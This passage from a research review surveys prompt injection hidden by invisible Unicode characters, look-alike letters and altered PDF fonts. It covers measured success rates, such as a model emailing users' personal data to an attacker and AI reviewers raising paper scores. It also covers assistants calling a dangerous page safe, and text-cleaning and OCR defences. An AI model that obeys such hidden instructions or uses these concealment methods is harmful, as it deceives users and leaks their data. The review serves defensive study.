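Khodayari and colleagues are the main exception. In their Common Crawl sample, they found instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion addresses, or about one in 124,000. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts. These counts are a minimum, partly because the archive omits most social media. They found another 3,312 instructions by searching for suspicious phrases in two services that scan internet servers, but cases found this way can't be used to estimate frequency.

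The reports also overlap. A site that tries to make AI agents buy running shoes appears both among Unit 42's twelve cases and in Zscaler's list of related sites, so adding up the companies' cases would count it twice.

The success of these attacks is even harder to measure, because a company that finds an instruction on a page usually can't see which AI systems read it or what they did next. Researchers therefore test models themselves, and the results depend on the task. Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages, and the commercial models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials. Zscaler gave its agents a payment tool and a programming problem that the fake licence appeared to solve, and 4 of 26 models paid. Models probably follow an instruction more often when it looks like a step in the user's task than when it interrupts the task.

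Low success rates can also be misleading, because a model that fails to answer hasn't resisted the attack. In the academic test, about a fifth of the trials with full HTML and a quarter of those with the raw server response ended in errors, mainly because the pages were too long for some models. These errors don't fully explain why attacks succeeded less often when the page kept its structure, though. A shorter structured version caused errors in only 3.5% of trials, and models still followed the injected instructions less often than with plain text.

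Most of the companies behind these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe. This affects which cases they choose and how they describe them, but it doesn't make the cases false, and they publish enough detail for others to check many of them. Unit 42 grades severity by what an instruction was apparently meant to do, so it rates a command to delete a database as critical even though it gives no evidence that any AI system obeyed it. Proofpoint, which sells automated detection systems, also had an interest in writing that such systems could easily detect the font cipher, but anyone can verify that claim from the way the cipher works.

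### Simple and elaborate concealment

Attackers usually seem to choose the simplest concealment that will get past the check they expect. Email filters look for brand names and suspicious words, so spammers break up those words. Scanners look for patterns in a phishing page's source, so the bank and DHL kits scrambled the source. Most people who plant instructions for AI systems write them in plain words and hide them by ordinary means or not at all, apparently because they expect little checking.

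The counts mostly agree. Most of the instructions in the academic survey were in places that browsers never display, so hiding them took no skill in disguising text. When pages used styling to hide instructions, the most common method was low contrast (2,397 cases), followed by covering the text with another element (1,860). In Unit 42's separate breakdown of the instructions' wording, 85.2% relied on persuasion, such as false claims of authority. Splitting up, garbling or encoding the text and using look-alike or invisible characters together made up less than 6%.

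These figures probably overstate attackers' preference for simple methods, because the searches by Google and the academic team could have missed phrases containing look-alike letters.

There are exceptions, such as the elaborate advertisement with 24 hidden prompts. Juniper Threat Labs' *Invisible obfuscation technique used in PAC attack* describes another, a phishing operation in early January 2025 against people connected with a major American political action committee. The attackers hid their program code with a fairly technical method, based on invisible characters, that a researcher had first shown publicly in October 2024, no more than three months earlier.

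Ready-made tools help explain these exceptions. The bank operation used a kit, and Juniper's researchers thought the political one probably did too. Once someone has built the difficult part, other criminals can use it without understanding it. The effort of altering a font therefore does little to stop attackers, and the technique may have been rare up to 2026 more because they seldom needed it than because it was hard.

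The web surveys are also weak evidence of how determined attackers behave, because many of the people they counted were not attacking anyone. A site owner who tells AI systems to leave personal data alone gains nothing from an elaborate disguise. The DHL campaign is better evidence because the phishers wanted credit card numbers and expected security software to inspect their pages. They chose an altered font.

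## Controlled tests of disguised and invisible characters on language models

Controlled tests can show whether a disguise made any difference to an AI system, because researchers alter a few characters and keep everything else the same. Reports from the live web seldom show this.

### The first tests

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested eight language systems, including commercial services from Google and Microsoft and open models from Facebook and IBM. The systems translated text, detected abuse, picked out names, identified emotions or judged whether one sentence contradicted another. The team altered each text up to five times, using look-alikes, invisible characters, or control characters that reorder or delete nearby text. One alteration could reduce performance significantly, and three made most of the systems practically useless.

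In one example, Google Translate turned "paypal" with a Cyrillic a into the Russian word for "father". With five alterations, the team could make Facebook's contradiction model give an answer of their choice in up to 80% of attempts, compared with about a third without any alteration. A program searched for the most damaging alterations, which took about seven minutes per sentence for translation. Random changes would presumably have done less harm.

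Invisible characters had no effect on three of the systems. Boucher and colleagues suggest that the tokenizers (the programs that split text into units for a model) ignored these characters, or that the characters had appeared in the models' training data.

Two years later, much of the same group tested search engines. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) put altered copies of 100 Wikipedia articles online and searched for the ordinary titles. The first ten Google results never included the copies written in look-alikes or with reordering characters. Google found copies containing either of two common invisible characters, so it evidently ignored those characters. Bing missed 98% of the copies with look-alikes or invisible characters.

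The researchers also typed altered titles into Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. Compared with plain titles, look-alikes changed 93% of the sources that Bing's chatbot cited and all of those that Bard cited. Invisible characters changed between 18% and 37% of the sources. Grammarly's plagiarism checker recognised none of 50 copied quotations after the team altered them. Most of these tests altered every character of a title or text, far more than the one to five alterations used in 2021. The chatbots have also changed completely since the tests.

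### How a tokenizer makes a familiar word strange

A language model processes text as numbered units called tokens, usually whole words or common parts of words. Developers build the vocabulary of tokens from letter sequences that occur often in a large collection of text, so a common English word is often a single token.

If someone replaces the a in "bank" with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, a person still reads "bank". The tokenizer works from code points, and hardly any text contains a Latin b followed by a Cyrillic a, so it has no token for the whole word and splits it into smaller pieces. Some older systems replace anything missing from the vocabulary with an "unknown" marker. In both cases the model receives tokens that seldom or never appeared in such a context during training. An invisible character inside a word has a similar effect because it separates letters that the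 tokenizer would otherwise keep together.

Splitting text into single-character tokens lowers large models' scores only slightly. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school maths problems with every character as a separate token and nothing added. The score of Qwen3-32B, a fairly large open model, fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while that of the smallest model in the same family fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

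Added characters did far more damage. The researchers inserted invisible characters throughout the text to stop exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. Another Qwen3 model's score fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 2.2% with three. DeepSeek-Reasoner still scored 70.6% with three, down from 94.4% on clean text.

The Qwen3 model's score with one insertion rose from 57.5% to 72.8% when the researchers told it to remove the extra characters first. The score dropped to 22.3% when they instead put a long, irrelevant introduction before each problem. Web pages are usually much longer than maths problems, and a short program can delete such characters without error, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model to clean its own input.

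A tokenizer can also convert some disguised characters to plain ones. *TokSuite* (2025) compared tokenizers on decorative versions of ordinary letters, such as full-width and circled ones. With seven of the eight tokenizers listed, accuracy fell by about 60% relative to plain text. It fell by 9% with the eighth, which applies NFKC, a Unicode normalization that replaces such letters with their plain equivalents. NFKC does not replace look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic a.

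*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular models usually recognise a look-alike character without help and treat it as the original, although they miss some that people read easily.

### Messages that no person can see

A message written entirely in invisible characters reaches a model only if the tokenizer keeps the characters and the model can decode them.

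In January 2025 the security company Trend Micro published a test of seven models, six of them from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the invisible instruction in 87.5% of attempts, and Mixtral 8x7B in 3.12%. When Trend Micro's filter screened the input first, the rate was zero for every model. The company sells that filter, but the result is plausible because a program can easily detect invisible characters.

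The most detailed test since then is in *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026), which gave five models trivia questions with a different answer hidden in invisible characters. The models answered with and without a tool for running code. The table shows how often each model gave only the hidden answer.

| Model | Without the code tool | With the code tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
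| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool helps so much because the model can write a short program that decodes the message. But these averages are higher than an ordinary attacker could expect, because in three of the four versions of the test, the model's instructions mentioned the hidden characters or explained how to decode them. Someone who controls only a web page can't normally change those instructions. Without any hint, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases without the tool and at most 11% with it. With both the tool and a hint, some combinations reached 100%.

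The unhinted figures are the better guide to how a model would respond to a planted web page. Even a rate of several per cent would matter for an agent that reads thousands of pages and can run code.

Graves encoded the message in two ways and found that each supplier's models were better at decoding one of them, so a filter that looks for only one encoding would miss messages that use the other. Graves also found that an openly hostile instruction succeeded less often than a neutral one with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2, but more often with Claude Sonnet 4. The results for the first two models suggest that their training covered familiar attack phrases.

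### What suppliers remove

Some suppliers now delete certain invisible characters before the model receives the text. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* (2024) notes that Microsoft had dealt with the weakness in Copilot by August 2024, and that WordPress appeared to remove these characters from blog posts.

The security company FireTail compared several assistants in September 2025. According to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude removed the invisible characters, while Gemini, Grok and others did not. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Gemini was still vulnerable. Gemini can read a user's email and calendar, so the consequences go beyond chat. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, a page that FireTail's researcher published under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar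 invitation whose title looks ordinary to the user but contains hidden text that Gemini reads.

These findings describe the products in September 2025, and a supplier can change what it removes in any update. They may also apply only to the suppliers' own apps. Graves tested the models through their APIs, where the Claude models could still decode invisible characters. Anyone who builds an agent on an API should therefore assume that nobody has removed such characters from the text.

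### Filters and disguised text

An input filter that uses a language model has its own tokenizer, so a disguise can affect the filter as well as the model it protects. In the 2021 tests, look-alikes and some other alterations reduced the performance of IBM's abuse detector by up to 75%. The detector's toxicity score for one insult dropped from 96.8% to 8.2%, although the insult would have looked the same to a reader.

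Newer measurements come mostly from detectors of AI-written text, which are convenient to study because researchers know whether a person or a model wrote each sample. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), one detector recognised every unaltered machine-written text, but only 59% after look-alikes replaced a fifth of the characters. Altering about 15 characters per text let 13% escape detection. A filter for planted instructions that relies on the same kind of classifier has the same weakness, though its error rates may differ.

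Disguises can also make a detector raise false alarms. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, altered both human and machine writing and ran it through nine detectors, each set to flag 1% of ordinary human texts. After they added invisible characters, one detector flagged 98% of the human texts. Earlier evaluations usually altered only the machine-written texts, so some detectors seemed to improve under attack when they were flagging almost anything that contained the characters. A filter with this fault would catch many disguised instructions but would also block harmless pages that contain invisible characters for ordinary reasons.

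### The benefit and cost of cleaning

Shill and Nandi then cleaned the altered texts and tested the detectors again. They deleted invisible characters, replaced look-alikes using a 47-entry table, and applied NFKC. This made 97% of the documents with invisible characters identical to their originals, and all nine detectors performed on these documents as they had on clean text. For documents with look-alikes, detection recovered to 86–104% of its normal level.

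They also tried the Unicode Consortium's full confusables data in place of their own table.

| Result | 47-entry table | Full Unicode data |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Detection of disguised texts, relative to clean ones | 86–104% | 80–105% |
| Unaltered documents changed | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full data removed more look-alikes but didn't improve detection, because it also damaged ordinary words, for example by turning a capital I into a lowercase l. But the small table had an advantage because it was made to cover the substitutions in the main test data. It would do worse against look-alikes it doesn't list.

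Guo and Wei (2026) measured the effect of cleaning text on prompt injection in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*. They built 6,200 pages in the style of social media and had several open models answer questions from them. Normalising the text cut the success rate of instructions that used invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8%, but barely changed the rate for instructions in hidden parts of a page, which went from 34.0% to 33.1%. The step Guo and Wei call normalisation also deleted control characters. This deletion probably caused most of the drop for invisible characters, because NFKC leaves most of them in place.

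The character-cleaning step added about 5 milliseconds to a query that typically took a second. When Guo and Wei combined it with the removal of hidden page elements, the share of questions the system could answer fell by about two percentage points. With all their defences in place, including a rule that answers must cite the retrieved text, planted instructions still succeeded in 4.7% of cases. About half of those cases involved instructions in plain, visible text, which character cleaning cannot remove.

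Developers also have to decide when to clean text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of another detector of AI-written text, reports that cleaning a text just before classifying it was an effective defence, but cleaning the training data backfired. A detector trained only on clean text can't learn from that training what disguised text looks like.

The cleaning program in that study removes accents and every invisible formatting character. This does little damage to English text, but it would misspell Persian and Malayalam words that need the invisible characters. Graves adds that deleting all invisible characters would break some emoji, and recommends looking for the specific patterns that hidden messages produce. The effect on other languages remains largely unmeasured, since Shill and Nandi's figures of 3% and 15% come only from English documents.

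It is safer to delete the unwanted characters once and send the same text to both the filter and the model than to clean only the filter's copy. If only that copy is cleaned, trackr.live explains, the filter can miss a hidden message that still reaches the model. The developer should also keep the original text, because cleaning destroys the evidence needed to investigate an attack.

Deleting invisible characters from English text is a nearly complete fix. Look-alikes are harder to fix, because a short replacement table misses some of them and a long one changes legitimate text.

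### Whether stronger models are safer

In each model family that Zhuo and colleagues tested, the larger models kept more of their accuracy when the text contained invisible characters.

The same ability can make a stronger model more vulnerable to hidden messages. With the code tool, GPT-5.2 gave the hidden answer about thirteen times as often as the weaker GPT-4o-mini. In Trend Micro's test, the rate rose from 31.25% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 87.5% for its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then fell to 56.25% for a revised version of that model. All of Trend Micro's percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 attempts per model, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Some of the weakest models may have done best in these tests because they couldn't decode the hidden message and so couldn't obey it.

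Capability alone doesn't determine how often a model gives the hidden answer, though. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it more often than Claude Opus 4, the larger model of the same generation. The rate also fell between the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that a supplier can reduce the problem without making a model less capable. The Graves and Trend Micro tests don't establish a trend because they used different messages and models, although Graves' results without hints look much better.

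A stronger model is not necessarily a better filter. Shill and Nandi ran one detection method with two different language models. The stronger model was better at recognising clean machine-written text, but it wrongly flagged 99.9% of the human-written texts that contained invisible characters, while the weaker one flagged 2% of them.

### A hidden question in ordinary letters

The most recent evidence on working assistants comes from a small test in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026). Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page. The stored text of one PDF also contained a sixth problem and several instructions for AI systems, all invisible to a reader. Howard gave each version to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex in a fresh session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

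With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved the five problems and the optional challenge on the page. With the altered one, both also solved the sixth problem and told the user that it was in the stored text but not on the visible page. They did not carry out the more suspicious requests, such as those to identify themselves or involving a cryptographic signature. Codex also stated that it was treating notes addressed to AI systems as content and not as instructions.

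Howard ran each condition once per assistant and could not control how either processed the PDF, so the test can't provide a failure rate. But it shows that two assistants in late 2026 could notice hidden text, report it and refuse the obviously strange parts, yet still do extra work because of the rest. This fits the web tests, in which models seemed more likely to follow an instruction that looked like a step in the user's work. An extra algebra problem does no harm, and a teacher would see it on the answer sheet. But if an agent were sending messages or changing files unsupervised, its user might learn of an extra task only after the agent had done it.

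Howard's hidden problem consisted of ordinary letters and digits, so stripping invisible characters, replacing look-alikes and applying NFKC would all have left it in place. Only a comparison with the printed page could have shown that the quiz was supposed to have five questions.

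## Controlled tests of altered fonts on document services and AI assistants

An altered font is another way to hide ordinary letters from a reader. Since 2017, researchers have measured the effects of such fonts, at first on services unrelated to language models.

### Document services in 2017

In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) tested plagiarism checkers, search engines and systems that assign papers to reviewers. These services extracted the stored text from PDF files and ignored the fonts, because running OCR on every page would have taken too much computing time.

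Large academic conferences use software to match each submitted paper with reviewers by comparing its frequent words with those in each reviewer's publications. An author with a friend on the committee could therefore fill the file with words the friend often uses, and use altered fonts to make them appear as the paper's real words. Markwood and colleagues tested this on a rebuilt version of the matching system used by INFOCOM, a networking conference. They loaded it with 2,094 recent papers by the 114 committee members of a security conference, then tried to steer 100 other papers to chosen reviewers. By replacing enough key words, they could match a paper to one chosen reviewer or to three at once. The test used a copy of the system, so it doesn't show whether the organisers of a real conference would have noticed.

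In the plagiarism test, the stored text was gibberish that the font displayed as readable, copied prose. The team left some words unaltered because any two English texts share common phrases, so a similarity score of zero would look odd. They aimed for a natural-looking score of 5% to 15% on ten published papers, and report that the method made the plagiarism checker Turnitin ineffective. Turnitin now advertises warnings about hidden text and replaced characters, but its examples don't include altered fonts.

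The team also submitted five well-known papers with altered fonts to four search engines. Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo listed them under words that readers of the page would not see, although Yahoo apparently treated them as spam at first. Google indexed the papers, but the attack failed there and Google later removed them. However, a later journal version, *Content Subversion Against Information-Based Systems* (Xiong, 2025), includes Google among the affected search engines and adds demonstrations with QR codes and barcodes.

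Five and ten documents are small samples, but that matters less here than it would in a test of a language model, because a program that ignores fonts does so every time. The search engines treated all five papers alike.

### Two sets of instructions in one PDF font

PDF files are especially open to this kind of mismatch. A web page stores code points, and the font only supplies their shapes. A PDF page stores codes that may have meaning only within a particular font. One part of the font determines the shape to draw for each code, and a separate, optional table gives the matching Unicode text so that people can search the document, copy from it or use a screen reader. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) points out that the PDF standard does not require the shape and the text to agree, so a font can draw an R while its table gives an A.

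If the table is missing, extraction software has to infer the text from the glyph names or the raw codes. Programs do this differently, so two programs that are both working as designed can extract different text from the same file.

Liu and Ming tested 16 PDF programs with a false table. Seven of the ten that both display pages and extract their text returned the false text, as did all six that only prepare text for other software. These six include tools that developers commonly use to feed documents to language models.

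### Instructions that a reader cannot see

Xiong and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the work on document services, were the first to test altered fonts on AI assistants in detail. In one set of experiments, the stored text tried to turn the assistant's answer towards a company's slogan or a political opinion, while the page displayed something harmless, such as a baseball report. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rates were:

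| Content promoted | PDF | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| Company slogan | 70% | 47% |
| Political opinion | 63% | 20% |

These are totals over up to three tries. On the first try, the rate for political opinions in PDFs was 50%. The percentages are all consistent with 30 trials in each condition. If that was the sample size, the difference between formats is convincing for political opinions but could be chance for slogans. Xiong and colleagues suggest that web page markup interferes with the hidden text, which would fit Khodayari and colleagues' finding that models followed planted instructions less often when the input kept the page's structure.

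Xiong and colleagues compared six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at 77% for slogans and 80% for political opinions, and the two Claude models were among the least vulnerable. They infer that greater language ability may make a model more vulnerable. Six models from two companies are too few to support this, because the companies also train their models differently.

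A second set of experiments tested whether hidden text could make Claude 3.7 Sonnet email a user's private information to an attacker. The user had already mentioned the information in the chat, connected a Gmail account and authorised the model to send messages without asking again. Each figure comes from 60 chats.

| Information | Direct request | Direct request, after a genuine email task | Disguised request |
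|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Age | 67% | 97% | 100% |
| Phone number | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Location | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Social Security number | 0% | Mostly refused | 20% |
| Credit card number | 0% | Mostly refused | 30% |

If the user had earlier asked for a genuine email, the model sometimes sent the attacker a message with the sensitive numbers removed. The disguised requests presented the transfer as something the user wanted, such as a backup.

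In the team's own statistical analysis, only the sensitivity of the information had a clear effect. Each step up, such as from a name to a phone number, cut the odds of success by about three quarters. The effects of an earlier email task and of the disguise were not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences in the table's raw rates. The results also depend heavily on the permission to send email without confirmation. All the models in both sets of experiments are now old.

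An earlier version of the paper also reports that Xiong and colleagues scanned their fonts with 60 antivirus products and none raised an alarm. Antivirus software looks mainly for harmful programs and known malware, which these fonts don't contain. None of the products checked for false glyphs, so the result doesn't show that the fonts can evade such a check.

### What the font contributed

The experiments had no control in which the same instruction appeared in an ordinary font, so the success rates do not show how much of the effect came from the font. A model that receives extracted text gets the same letters in either font. The published version of the paper adds a comparison close to such a control.

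Ten volunteers, who had technical backgrounds but knew nothing about prompt injection, each looked at 20 documents with visible instructions and 20 with instructions hidden by a font. They flagged 144 of the 200 documents with visible instructions and none of the 200 with hidden ones. Xiong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the documents the volunteers had not flagged. The model blocked 11 of the 56 with visible instructions (20%) and 42 of the 200 with hidden ones (21%). After both checks, 22.5% of the visible instructions and 79% of the hidden ones succeeded.

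The altered font made almost no difference to the model. Nearly all the gain came from the people, who could no longer see anything objectionable. The comparison is limited because the team does not state that the two sets used the same wording, and because the 56 visible instructions were the ones that volunteers had missed, so they may not be typical. A test against white or tiny lettering would also have been useful, since those methods hide text from a casual reader with much less effort.

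Altered fonts can get instructions past a filter that looks for signs of concealment, such as white lettering, because the text keeps a normal size and colour. People often describe the method as a way past filters, and Xiong and colleagues list resistance to filters among its main advantages, but it does not help against a filter that reads the words. When the stored text is the instruction, such a filter receives it in plain letters and is as likely to recognise it as in any other document. The filter may still fail for other reasons, as GPT-4o did about four times in five.

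### Reviews of research papers

Much of the same team later ran a larger experiment on AI systems that review research papers. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review two copies of each of 898 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference. The second copy had an instruction at the top asking for a favourable review. An altered font made the instruction look like a copyright notice or similar text.

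The team focused on papers that a model had originally scored below 8 out of 10. The table shows how often the score rose for six of the models.

| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74% | 73% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 13% | 9% |

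Across the three conferences, GPT-4o-mini raised the scores of 67% of its low-scoring papers to at least 8, while GPT-5.4 did so for 2%. This contradicts the earlier suggestion that more capable models are more vulnerable, at least for OpenAI's models. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave higher scores to about three quarters of its low-scoring papers even though it was released in May 2026, so the supplier's training seems to matter more than the model's age.

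A success rate measured on one set of papers may not hold for another. With the same instruction, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 96% on one set to 26% on another. Some rates are also based on very few papers. Llama 3.3 raised every low score it had given to ICLR 2023 papers, but there were only about ten such scores.

The two studies' results differ on where an instruction works best and whether repeating it helps. In the 2025 tests on GPT-4o, slogans worked best near the top of a document (40% success, against 20% at the bottom), and repetition raised the success rate from 10% to as much as 50%. In the 2026 tests on Gemini 3 Flash, instructions worked best at the bottom, where 91% of scores rose, and repetition had no consistent effect. The wording mattered most. Because the studies used different models and documents, neither result looks like a general rule.

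Li and colleagues had no control with an ordinary font either, so their figures measure how models respond to an instruction in the text, whether or not an altered font put it there. GPT-5.4's reviews contained fewer negative remarks for around a third of the altered papers, although its scores barely changed. The study did not repeat the reviews of the unaltered papers, so it cannot show how much of this difference was ordinary variation between reviews.

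### Harmful directions on the page

In LayerX's fan-fiction test, by contrast, the harm was in the directions that the page displayed to the user. The font turned a passage of stored gibberish into those directions. The page also hid the fan fiction by shrinking it to one pixel and giving it the colour of the background, which is the sort of concealment that simple software can detect.

A text filter cannot detect the harm here and could at most flag the gibberish. LayerX found that the eleven assistants missed the danger even when the questions were designed to help them find it, and that in many cases they encouraged the user to follow the directions. It does not report a control page with the same directions in an ordinary font. Most assistants would probably have recognised on such a page that the commands hand over control of a computer, but this is an assumption.

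The company reported the problem to seven suppliers in mid-December 2025. According to its account, they replied as follows.

| Supplier | Outcome | Reason for closing the report |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Accepted on 17 December and later fixed | |
| Google | Accepted on 17 December as high priority, closed on 27 January 2026 | Relies too much on social engineering |
| Anthropic | Closed on 16 December | Social engineering and the content of answers are out of scope |
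| Dia | Closed on 16 December | Covers prompt injection only if it steals data or acts as the user |
| OpenAI | Closed on 17 December | Too little impact, and out of scope |
| Perplexity | Closed on 17 December | A known limitation of language models |
| xAI | Closed on 17 December | Problems with models go to a different contact |

The suppliers have a reasonable argument that the attack is social engineering, which means tricking people into harming themselves. It works only if the user types in the commands. No code runs on the supplier's servers, and no data leaves the user's account. Perplexity compared it to reading bad advice on any website and choosing to follow it.

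That comparison leaves out what the user did in between. In LayerX's scenario, the user was suspicious of the page and sensibly asked the assistant for a second opinion. The assistant declared the page safe without having seen it as the user did. A programme that pays rewards for security flaws needs limits, and the suppliers may well have applied theirs correctly. But those limits determine which reports a company will pay for, and a wrong answer to a question about safety is a fault in the product whether or not anyone earns a reward for finding it. LayerX recommends that an assistant not call a page safe if it can't render it, a change that would cost almost nothing.

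LayerX sells browser security, so it benefits if people believe that AI assistants can't protect them, and some of its claims go well beyond the evidence. It writes that a custom font can compromise "every AI system in the market", but it tested eleven assistants that read a page's text without rendering it. It also suggests, without evidence, that Google may have closed the report because a fix would take too much effort. Its central result is still easy to believe, because software that never uses the font can't read the directions.

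### A false word in a contract

The assistants in that test could only read text. Newer AI agents can also run programs, so they can choose to render a document as an image and run OCR on it. Tritium's *Noroboto* (2026) describes when they did this. Tritium, which makes software for legal documents, worked with a group of lawyers and programmers to find out whether one side in a negotiation could use an altered font to mislead the other side's AI tools.

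The team first altered a whole agreement so that it looked normal on the page but was stored as meaningless private-use characters. ChatGPT 5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved an early version as a simple cipher. It also found the characters' original names, which the team had accidentally left in the font. When the team made the cipher harder, the strongest agents rendered the document as an image and read it with OCR. Free services did much worse, often failing to summarise the agreement and inventing its contents. One named Google as a party to it.

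Agents were easier to mislead when most of the document was readable. In one test, the altered font affected only the part of a confidentiality agreement that extended its duties to a company's successors. When given the Word version, some services, especially cheaper ones, answered questions about that part incorrectly.

The smallest change was the most effective. The page stated that Maryland law governed the agreement, but the stored text named Delaware. Every service the team tested answered "Delaware" when given a Word file, and most did when given a PDF. The team suspects that agents avoid the extra work of OCR when the text they already have looks usable. It did not test that explanation, but the explanation fits all three results, because gibberish gives an agent an obvious reason to look at the document itself, while an ordinary place name does not.

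Tritium doesn't report how many services it tested or how many trials it ran, and it was developing a font check for its own product, so its tests should be treated as demonstrations. Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) provide some independent support. They tested six AI platforms on PDFs with altered fonts and found that most platforms that extracted the text got it wrong, while those that used OCR read the visible words correctly.

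### Which reader misses the problem

Whether a text filter or a person can detect an altered font depends on what is stored and what is displayed.

| Stored text | Displayed text | Filter that reads the stored text | Person who reads the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Harmful directions | Cannot read the directions but may notice the gibberish | Can read the directions |
| Instruction to an AI system | Harmless text | Can read the instruction | Sees nothing wrong |
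| Ordinary but false statement | True statement | Finds nothing unusual | Sees nothing wrong |

The false statement is the hardest to catch because both versions look normal. Even a better filter would have no reason to flag "Delaware" in the stored text, since it is neither an instruction nor a suspicious word, and the lawyer who reads "Maryland" on the page has no reason to question it. Someone would find the error only by comparing the page with the stored text or with the assistant's answer. The steered reviewer assignments of 2017 worked the same way, since the paper and the stored key words each looked like normal research.

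A developer therefore can't rely on one defence against all attacks that use altered fonts. An input filter is useful against hidden instructions, and a person who reads the page carefully may be the last protection against harmful directions, but neither would have caught the change in the contract.

### The route from the file to the model

The effect of an altered font also depends on how a service prepares a document before the model receives it. Liu and Ming tested this on seven commercial AI services, using 25 kinds of mismatch between the displayed and the extracted text. One was a false font table, and eight others involved missing or unusual font information. The rest used invisible text, text in a misleading order, or replacement text of the kind meant for screen readers. The stored text contained false claims and answers rather than instructions, and the prompts asked for a summary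 or a fact.

Unlike the others, this study included control runs that used the same documents with only the mismatch removed. In those 1,260 runs, no model produced the false claim or answer. Of the 169 combinations of mismatch, service and task that succeeded, 161 did so in at least eight of ten attempts.

The table shows how many of the 25 mismatches affected each of five of the services through the programming interface (API) and through the web chat.

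| Model | API | Web chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

The model's ability explains little of this. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ greatly in ability, but the same 15 mismatches affected all three, presumably because they share Anthropic's software for reading PDFs. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 mismatches through OpenAI's API but only 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. A false font table worked on GPT-5.4 through both services and still worked on its successor, GPT-5.5. Running a model on one's own computer did not help much. Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for doing so, passed on the false text for 16 and 17 of the mismatches, respectively.

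A model will appear to resist a hidden instruction if the text-extraction software never passes it on. Some of the differences between models in the slogan and peer-review tests may therefore have come from that software.

Gemini's web chat appears to be the exception, but only for shorter documents. It had no failures at first, so Liu and Ming added harmless pages in front of the altered one. There were still no failures at 40 or 80 pages, but at 120 pages, 21 of the 25 mismatches worked, including the false font table. The most likely explanation is that Google's software rendered the pages of shorter documents and switched to text extraction for long ones to save money. The user received no sign of the switch, and anyone who had tested the service with a one-page file would have concluded that it was safe.

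## Tests of checks that compare text with its appearance

A program has to examine the shapes a font draws to detect that the font has been altered. Researchers and companies have published several ways of doing this since 2017. Nearly all use OCR, and they differ mainly in what they give the OCR software to read.

### Three designs

The contract that displays "Maryland" but stores "Delaware" shows how the designs work.

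Whole-page OCR replaces text extraction, so the model receives the words that OCR reads on the rendered page, in this case "Maryland". This works without detecting the false font, but the drawback is that the false font goes unnoticed.

The patent *Content masking attacks against information-based services and defenses thereto* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a glyph check, which tests a document's font. Software reads a character code from the file, draws the character in that font, runs OCR on the drawing and compares the result with the code. If the code for D produces an M, the font is suspect.

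Comparison software extracts the stored text, renders the page, runs OCR on the image and reports where the two texts differ, in this case "Delaware" and "Maryland". LayerX recommends this comparison for AI assistants, along with inspecting the font's character table, but it tested neither.

In the talk *Invisible Ink*, Wermelinger (2025), an engineer at a PDF software company, describes another kind of comparison, in which software removes any content that doesn't affect the rendered image. This removes invisible text, but it can't detect an altered font, because the letters appear on the page, but with the wrong shapes.

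### Drawing each glyph once

Markwood and colleagues proposed a glyph check in 2017 because they considered OCR of a whole document too slow and too prone to false alarms. A paper of the kind they studied contains 50,000 to 75,000 characters but only 100 to 2,000 different glyphs. A font draws the same character code the same way each time, so the OCR software needs to read each glyph only once, which reduces the number of characters it reads by a factor of 25 to 750.

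A font file can hold up to 65,536 characters, so testing them all could take as long as reading the whole paper. The program therefore scans the document first and tests only the characters used in it.

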